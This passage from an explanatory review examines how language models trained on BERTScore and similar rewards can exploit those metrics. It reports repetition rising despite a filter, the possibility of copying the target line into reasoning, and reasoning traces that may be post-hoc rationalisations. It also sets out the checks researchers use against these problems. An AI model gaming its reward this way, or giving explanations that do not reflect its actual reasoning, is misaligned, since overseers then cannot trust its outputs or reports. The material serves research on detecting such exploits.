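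Better reference answers also helped. In the original data, the question "How was the image taken?" sometimes had the answer "CT" and sometimes "axial", so a correct answer could receive a lower reward for giving the wrong kind of detail. Rui and colleagues had a larger model rewrite such questions and answers to match each other. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on both kinds of question together, the rewriting raised its accuracy from 73.6 to 77.5 per cent on the training datasets and from 51.8 to 53.0 per cent on others. In separate experiments, they varied the data, the model size and the order of training, but not the terms of the reward, so BERTScore's own contribution is unknown.

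The video role-playing study by Wang and colleagues also combines its BERTScore reward for dialogue with three others. One checks the output format, another compares the model's description of the scene with the video, and a third measures how much the description and reasoning raise the probability of the character's actual next line. These are the average ratings from an LLM judge:

| Training | Average rating |
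|---|---|
| Original model | 69.17 |
| Worked examples only | 69.79 |
| Full mixture | 73.13 |
| Without the scene reward | 72.44 |
| Without the next-line reward | 69.90 |
| Other weights, with BERTScore weighted most | 70.26 |

The full mixture clearly helped, and most of the gain depended on the next-line reward. Again, no run left out BERTScore. The closest test raised BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2 and kept the other three weights at 1.0. Ratings fell by about three points on both visual grounding and how well the line suited the character and situation. The researchers think too much weight on similarity pushes the model towards surface matching. That is plausible, but the change in weight was small and the main results come from single training runs, so chance may explain part of the drop.

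### Checks that use another metric

The usual safeguard is to evaluate the trained model with a metric not used in its training. Lavie and colleagues give translation developers this advice, but their results also suggest that switching to another metric isn't enough. The candidate-only baseline gained 0.112 when they removed the tuned systems, more than COMET-22 did, although developers have little reason to train on a metric that doesn't use the source. Both metrics were trained on WMT ratings, so training a model on one such metric may produce text that the others overrate too. A shared encoder is a less likely explanation, because BERTScore and YiSi-1 also used XLM-RoBERTa and their agreement hardly changed.

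A held-out check is more informative when it measures something the reward doesn't. Zhao and colleagues ran such a check on patient summaries, a kind of text that wasn't in the training data. After four rounds of training on their mixed reward, a different judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated answers about the patient's main complaint at 0.51, up from 0.38. But on simple rule-based checks, the share of correct ages fell from 49 to 27 per cent, and the share of correct sexes fell from 96 to 70 per cent, the same as for a model that answered without any text. Few of the training questions were about such facts.

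Combining several metrics in an *ensemble* helps only if their errors differ. Suppose four metrics have errors of equal variance, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two. Averaging the metrics lowers the error variance by just 15 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the errors were independent. BERTScore, YiSi-1 and a whole-text cosine would all tend to give high scores to a trace with one wrong digit, so their average would too. Adding a program that checks the arithmetic would help much more than adding a fourth embedding metric. The collapse to 55.2 per cent in the medical study also suggests that adding more rewards can make training worse if one of them is easy to exploit.

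### Penalties for known tricks

Penalties work best against an exploit that the developer has already noticed. Using F1 instead of recall, for example, discourages padding. The overlap and path rewards in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* both include a repetition penalty, but neither penalty would stop a model from mentioning each expected term once without reasoning about it.

A filter can also fail against the very behaviour it targets. Zhao and colleagues flagged a reconstruction as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences were repeats, and never used a flagged text as the preferred example. Repetition grew anyway. With Mistral Small as both the source of the activations and the model that wrote the reconstructions, the results changed like this:

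| Stage | Score on questions | Repetitive outputs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.473 | 0.3% | 26 words |
| After one round | 0.523 | 30.1% | 39 words |
| After four rounds | 0.587 | 55.5% | 47 words |

By the last round, more than half the outputs were repetitive, yet the score was at its highest. One possible reason is that texts just below the threshold could still be preferred examples, and another model can still use a repeated fact to answer a question. The researchers accept some repetition if the information survives. Repetition would be a more serious fault in a reasoning trace that people have to read.

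In the role-playing study, the next-line reward rises if the reasoning makes the correct line easier to predict, so a model could raise it by writing the line into the reasoning. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues use the ROUGE-L check to find copied sentences, delete them before calculating the reward, and subtract a penalty for copying. Both steps rely on shared words, so they might miss a close paraphrase of the line.

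### Fresh human checks

Because training changes the texts a model writes, people need to rate new ones. In the critique study, human critiques were too expensive to collect for all the training data, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the similarity reward for examples without them. Its predictions became less accurate as the main model's critiques changed, so they kept retraining it on the main model's new critiques of examples that had human critiques. The resulting main model did about as well as one trained with human critiques for every example. The same approach could keep a learned metric for reasoning traces up to date, as long as the human references remain good.

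New ratings are most useful when people compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the metric's score has risen but the human ratings haven't, the model has probably learned to exploit the metric. Human comparisons in the role-playing study showed the same overall pattern as the LLM judge's, which makes the study's gains more credible.

A small sample will miss rare faults. If 1 per cent of outputs contain a particular exploit, someone has to read about 300 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Reading the highest-scoring outputs is a more efficient way to look for exploits, but it can't show how common they are.

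Human readers also can't tell whether training has made a trace more faithful. Training pressure on traces can make them less informative about the model. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 pairs of responses from a driving model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded better driving. The predicted path often improved even when the reasoning was unchanged or worse. They then trained a model with a reward from a learned critic that checks whether the observations, reasoning and actions fit together. A trace can score highly with this critic and be a post-hoc rationalisation.

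They therefore added a check that doesn't depend on the critic. If a model says it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, it should drive straight on when an image editor removes the tree. The trained model was about 1.6 times as responsive to rare scenes of this kind as a leading existing model. This is better evidence than a higher score from the critic, because a model can't pass the test by writing a more convincing explanation.
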